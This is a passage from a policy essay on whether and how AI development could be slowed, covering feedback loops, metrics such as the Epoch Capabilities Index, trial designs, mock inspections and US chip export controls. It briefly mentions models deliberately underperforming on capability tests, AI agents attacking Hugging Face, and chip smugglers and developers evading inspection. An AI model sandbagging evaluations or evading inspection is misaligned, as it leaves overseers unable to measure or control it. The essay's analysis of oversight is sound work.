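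Grace's strongest point is that technologies can be slowed, as the historical record clearly shows. The record doesn't show that a particular restriction on AI would work, and her examples range so widely, from new ethical norms to outright bans, that the success of one is little evidence that another would succeed. One of her suggestions has a direct historical precedent. During the Second World War, Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged to withhold nuclear research from publication so that it would not help Germany. AI companies could likewise stop sharing methods that speed up automated research, which would reduce the leakage in Burtsev's model without requiring anyone to stop work.

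### A technology that speeds up its own development

None of the six technologies did much to improve itself. Better methods for copying genes helped biologists develop further methods, but people still planned and carried out every experiment. This gave governments time to notice and correct mistakes. NIH's guidelines had no revision procedure for two and a half years, with little consequence beyond complaints from scientists.

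A slow response would be more dangerous with AI. Suppose a government takes two years to discover and stop a violation. If the hidden project improves by 10% a year, it will have improved by 21% by the time the government stops it. If its performance doubles every ten months, as in the earlier example of a strong feedback loop, it will have improved more than fivefold. Both rates are invented. The Soviet biological programme ran for 17 years without giving the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, but a secret AI project might gain one in a small fraction of that time.

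AI Impacts raises the related problem of how much failure the world can tolerate. Most of the danger from nuclear power grows with the number of plants, so a rule that stops nine out of ten plants from being built prevents most of the harm. If a single AI model could cause a global disaster, a rule that stopped nine out of ten such models might achieve almost nothing. It would still help if it delayed the first such model, but how much would depend on what people did with the extra time.

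Self-improvement also makes reassuring evidence go out of date sooner. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology's dangers partly by waiting and partly by using it. Holding back has drawbacks, but it preserves the option to stop if the technology proves dangerous. The paper considers the 2023 public letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because people had since learned a good deal from stronger models, and those models had not caused significant harm. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

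NIH relaxed its DNA guidelines as evidence accumulated. Biologists only had to establish once that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe, and the finding remained true as the rules changed. AI developers replace their models every few months, and the results of a safety test done on one model may not apply to its successor. A restriction on AI that loosened in the same way would therefore need new evidence for each generation of models.

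## What evidence would show that an intervention works

A restriction that requires new evidence for each generation of models also requires an agreed way to interpret that evidence. Developers might comply with a rule without doing less research, do less research without slowing capability growth much, or slow capability growth without reducing risk. A trial therefore needs to measure compliance, research effort, capability growth and risk separately.

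### What to measure

Auditors may find few violations because developers are complying or because the auditors miss things. Planting fake violations helps estimate how many they miss. If auditors catch 30% of the planted violations and find three real ones, the true number is probably closer to ten. Even an accurate count would miss cases where a developer follows the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose, for example by moving capability research into a permitted category.

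For research effort, Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of all the inputs, weighting each by its share of the research budget. Suppose a developer spends 60% of its budget on compute for experiments, 30% on staff and 10% on running AI researchers. A rule halves the compute for experiments, and the developer responds by hiring a fifth more staff and running twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then falls by about 25%, half of what the headline cut suggests. (These figures are invented.)

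A measure of how much AI labour a developer uses doesn't capture the quality of that labour, so it would show no effect from a rule that made researchers use older models. Total spending is easier to report but harder to interpret. Chips get cheaper even though salaries don't, so a developer with a flat budget can still run more experiments every year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best single measure of capability growth. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, so a developer would find it harder to game than any one test. But public scores cover only the models that companies release. A rule that delayed releases would slow the public index even if internal models kept improving at the same pace. Assessors would therefore have to test internal models too, and check for deliberate underperformance on those tests.

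The index also becomes less precise as models approach full marks on the hardest tests. In a toy model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of *FrontierMath*, a set of difficult mathematics problems, determines an AI model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4. The essay warns against trusting the exact curves, but any test loses precision near its maximum score.

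Risk is the hardest of the four to measure. Incident counts can mislead when monitoring improves. If a developer has 50 incidents a year and detects 20% of them, it reports 10. If incidents then fall to 40 but better monitoring lets the developer detect 60% of them, it reports 24, and safety seems to have worsened when it has improved.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that an intervention works. The AI Futures Project's illustrative limit was a 1% chance of disaster per company per month. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was below this limit, three companies would need to operate for more than eight years without a disaster, and their models would have changed many times by then. A trial can realistically check only whether developers used the extra time well. For example, assessors could list known safety faults at the start and test at the end which ones developers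 had fixed.

### How long a trial has to last

If ECI scores rise by 15 points a year, a two-week pause delays about 0.6 points of progress. The gap between two models can change by at least that much from one version of the index to another. Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Opus 4.7, but the gap is 1.8 points in the data Epoch AI used on 1 September. Rounding may explain part of the change. The uncertainty about any one model's score is even larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scores 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. The company pauses of 2026 were therefore far too short to have a visible effect on the index.

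If the pace of progress halved for six months, scores would end up about 3.75 points below trend, which is still hard to detect. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the record-setting models up to June 2026 and used it to forecast the next record. Its central estimate for early December is 168.8, with a 90% range of 165.2 to 175.0. If the pace had halved in June, a typical new record in December would have scored about 165.4, just inside that range. A test based on one such model would therefore miss the slowdown at least half the time.

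The table gives rough times for larger and smaller effects. It assumes a normal pace of 15 points a year, a single new record model, a bell-shaped scatter and a range that keeps widening as it does in late 2026.

| Effect on the pace | Gap after six months | Gap after a year | Time to an even chance of detection | Time to a four-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stops | 7.5 points | 15 points | 3 months | 4 months |
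| Progress halves | 3.75 points | 7.5 points | 6 months | 10 months |
| Progress slows by a fifth | 1.5 points | 3 points | 20 months | Nearly 4 years |

These times are counted from when new models begin to reflect the rule, which may be months after it takes effect. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more, and testing and release come after that. A trial that halves the pace would need to last at least a year. The nine-month rule on research models, which by the earlier estimate would slow ordinary progress by about a fifth, could run for most of a presidential term without causing a clearly detectable change in the index.

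A longer trial also gives other causes more time to affect the result. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A discovery of similar size during a trial could completely hide the effect of a rule that halved the pace.

An ordinary gap between record scores could also be mistaken for evidence that an intervention worked. In Epoch AI's data, no model set a new record between 9 June and 1 September 2026, and the best score ended the period about 2.7 points below the trend. Someone could easily attribute this slowdown to OpenAI's summer pause, but the two intervals between records from September 2024 to March 2025 were both longer, at 96 and 104 days, and no company had announced a pause then.

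### Chip export controls

American controls on chip exports to China are the best-measured attempt so far to slow AI development. They have lasted four years, the dates of changes to them are known, and anyone can compare Chinese models with American ones. However, they aim to hold back only one country rather than slow the core loop everywhere.

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, and advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly but were otherwise similar. The government restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. In December 2024 the government also restricted high-bandwidth memory. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and in December agreed to sales of the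 stronger H200.

Under the latest change, made on 16 November 2026, exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and data centres that use American chips must check their customers more strictly, according to wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that a day later Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China.

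Compliance has been patchy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000, but the wide range shows that the true number is very uncertain. According to one American indictment, smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies so that inspectors would think the real ones were still there. Chinese companies have also rented time on Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia.

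The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes new research that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If the method proves reliable, inspectors could detect some violations without finding the chips. But it works only on models whose developers publish the weights, and a developer that knew about the patterns might learn to remove them.

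The controls have probably reduced China's compute by a large amount. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of total performance in their dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%, though the dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI compute. The number of chips licensed is a poor guide to the number delivered. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the number that officials had approved by May.

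The effect on capability is much harder to establish. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for five Chinese models, each the best from China when it came out.

| Chinese model | ECI | Points behind the best American model | Months since an American model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, June 2024 | 125.3 | 3.5 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | 6.6 | 8 |
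| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 |

Supporters of the controls can point out that the gap in points nearly tripled between January 2025 and May 2026, while critics can point out that China was 15 months behind in 2024 and is about four months behind now. The two measures diverge because American progress sped up, so each month of delay now corresponds to more points. Both measures are imprecise. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score alone corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months.

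Analysts disagree mainly about what China would have built without the controls, and the same figures are consistent with opposite answers. By the ECI relation described earlier, training with 2.2 times less compute would explain the whole gap in July 2026. If Chinese training runs were five times smaller, as the national shares of compute might suggest, the gap should have been about 10 points, twice what it was. The controls may have worked, with Chinese developers making up half the loss by smuggling chips and copying American models. Developers may also have responded to scarcity by finding more efficient methods. Or compute may matter less than the relation implies, in which case the controls achieved little.

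DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, a type that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Its success mostly reflected a gap in the original export controls, which the government had since closed. It therefore did not settle whether the controls work, though critics took it as proof that they had failed. Chips take months to install and models take months more to train, so each version of the controls affected models only after officials had changed the rules again.

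The November rule could have provided a cleaner test if it had been the only change. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China," a prediction that can be checked over the next year. But Nvidia stopped its licensed sales at almost the same time, and Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models, which leaves Chinese developers less to copy. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, ECI scores won't show which of the three changes was responsible.

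The comparison also leaves out how many copies of a model each country can run. A country with few chips may train a model that nearly matches the best American one, yet be unable to run many copies of it. The core loop needs many copies, so the controls could weaken China's loop considerably while barely changing its place in model rankings. Nobody has measured the effect on risk. A larger American lead might make Washington more willing to slow down, or it might persuade Beijing that it must not.

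### Tests that could answer sooner

Governments would learn more from a restriction if they introduced it in a way that allowed a fair comparison. One method is staggered adoption, in which companies start following a rule at different times, in random order. The companies that haven't started yet show what would have happened without the rule.

This method has limited statistical power because there are only a few frontier developers. Three companies can start in only six orders, so even a pattern that matched the rule perfectly would arise by chance one time in six. Companies that start first would also lose ground to those that wait, which could rush through work before their own start date. Starting the companies three months apart would limit that unfairness. But halving the pace for three months would make a difference of less than two ECI points, so the trial would have to measure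 research directly.

If every regulated company has to start at the same time, analysts can compare the change in those companies' rate of progress with the change in a group that the rule doesn't affect. Suppose the regulated developers slow from 15 points a year to 9, while the comparison group slows from 12 to 10 for unrelated reasons. The rule then accounts for about 4 of the 6 points by which the regulated developers slowed. Chinese developers would make a poor comparison group because they copy American models and would slow down too, so analysts would underestimate the rule's effect.

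A better comparison might be between research inside the companies that a rule covers and similar research there that it doesn't. Using several measures would also be safer than using one, because a flaw in one test is unlikely to produce the same break in all of them. When Epoch AI looked for a change of pace, it tested four measures, including the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index.

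Experiments inside a developer would give the quickest answers. To test the nine-month rule, the developer could randomly assign half of a set of research tasks to teams using the newest model and the other half to teams using a model from nine months earlier. Both groups would get the same compute, and outside assessors would check the results. At a rate of progress of 15 ECI points a year, the two models would differ by about 11 points.

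Such a trial could also test competing estimates of the core loop's strength. If the return to research is 1, as assumed earlier, each estimate predicts a different result:

| Strength of the core loop | How much more research the newest model would allow |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (the top of Naam's range) | 1.4 times as much |
| 0.56 (from Anthropic's staff survey) | 2.6 times as much |
| 1 (the threshold) | 5.4 times as much |

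About 40 tasks in each group would usually be enough to tell the first two results apart, if task times typically vary by a factor of nearly three. With week-long tasks, a developer could finish the trial within a few months. The main danger is that short tasks might not represent all research, especially the parts that depend on large training runs. The trial also would not show how developers adapt later, for instance by running many more copies of the older model.

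Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar experiment to find out how well compute and labour can replace each other, a question the wage and price data left unresolved. Developers would give teams random amounts of each. Because this is expensive, they also suggest two cheaper versions. One is to vary AI labour instead of human labour. The other is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both.

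The managers' answers could rule out some values of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If labour can't replace compute at all, doubling the researchers alone adds nothing to research effort. If labour and compute each take half the budget, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 41% at an elasticity of 1 and by 47% at 2.58, the higher published estimate. Managers could probably distinguish a 41% increase from no increase, but not from a 47% increase.

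Mock inspections would test enforcement before anyone relied on it. A neutral referee would hide forbidden training runs among a developer's normal work, or unregistered chips in a building, and inspectors would try to find them without knowing how many there were. Some sites should have no violations, so that the test also measures false alarms.

These tests need many attempts. If inspectors find 18 of 20 hidden violations, their true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of violations, they would have to find 59 in a row. A referee may also hide things less cleverly than a government would, so the results are best read as an upper limit on inspectors' real success rate. The same exercise could test AI auditors. The AI Futures Project points out that these suit confidential work, because an inspector can erase an AI's memory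 afterwards.

Small pilots would show whether a rule is practical. The AI Futures Project has proposed a trial in which 5 to 20% of compute goes to published safety research. If effort grows with the square root of compute, and the whole share comes from capability research, that research would lose between 2.5% and 11% of its effort. The effect on the ECI would be well under one point a year, so whether AI slowed down would be a poor measure of the pilot's success. The pilot could show whether companies publish what they should, whether outside reviewers find the work useful, and how much of it rivals use to make their own models more capable.

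Governments could also begin with monitoring alone. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, practising how to verify the share of compute that serves outside customers without yet requiring any particular share. This would place little burden on developers and produce a record of normal behaviour to compare with later.

### The data a trial needs

Most of these tests depend on figures only developers have. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like companies to publish and consider three gaps the most important: how fast algorithms improve inside the companies; how companies divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and AI researchers; and how much AI contributes to technical advances.

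| Data requested | What is public now | What it would show in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train each model since 2024, including later stages of training | Uncertain outside estimates | Whether progress came from better algorithms or larger training runs |
| Staff numbers, by seniority and by role | Estimates of total headcount | Whether companies hired people to replace lost compute |
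| Compute for experiments, by field and over time | Estimates for a few companies and years | Whether a limit on compute reduced research |
| Compute for running AI researchers, by field and over time | Almost nothing | How far AI has taken over research |
| Total research spending, with an index of prices | Estimates for several companies, but no series over time | A check on the other measures of effort |
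| AI's share of technical advances and its results on real training problems | Company surveys and benchmarks | How strongly better models speed up research |
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes | Mostly small-scale experiments | Whether a cap on training runs blocks discoveries |
| Spending on data, revenue, and the cost of raising money | Revenue estimates and little else | Whether the economic loop weakened |

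Companies would have to report levels as well as growth rates. OpenAI reported that coding inference's share of its research compute grew 100-fold, which could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The data should also begin at least a year before a trial. Otherwise a developer could inflate its early figures and then report a large fall.

An independent body could protect trade secrets by collecting the figures and publishing only the comparisons the trial needs. It should hold the raw data from the start so that no company can withdraw them if the results look bad.

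### Predictions to fix in advance

People on every side of this debate could explain away almost any result. Opponents could say that a slowdown was coming anyway, and supporters could say that a rule that failed to slow progress was too weak. Before a trial begins, each side should therefore write down what it expects, which measure will decide the matter, and what result would count against its view. They should also agree on which results would be inconclusive, since the uncertainty in the ECI makes such results likely.

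The table suggests a starting point. The thresholds are illustrative, and the people who hold each position would need to accept or replace them.

| Position | What it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| National rules can slow the core loop | Teams limited to nine-month-old models get much less research done | They get at least 90% as much done, or developers make up the loss within six months |
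| An international halt is verifiable | Inspectors find most hidden chips and training runs, even when a skilled team hides them | Inspectors still miss more than half in a second round of mock inspections |
| Stronger oversight should come first | Embedded evaluators find serious faults that the company's reports leave out, and somebody acts on them | Evaluators report serious faults and neither the company nor a regulator responds within 60 days |
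| The loop is too weak to justify slowing development | The newest model allows at most 1.4 times as much research as one 11 ECI points lower | It allows more than 2.5 times as much in two successive generations |
| Slowing down would hand China the lead | Chinese models keep gaining about 14 ECI points a year after American developers slow down | Their gains fall by at least half over a full year, with no new limits on their chips |
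| Adapting to AI works better than restricting it | Serious incidents become rarer as defences improve, while models keep advancing | Incidents keep rising for a year despite better defences, after correcting for better detection |
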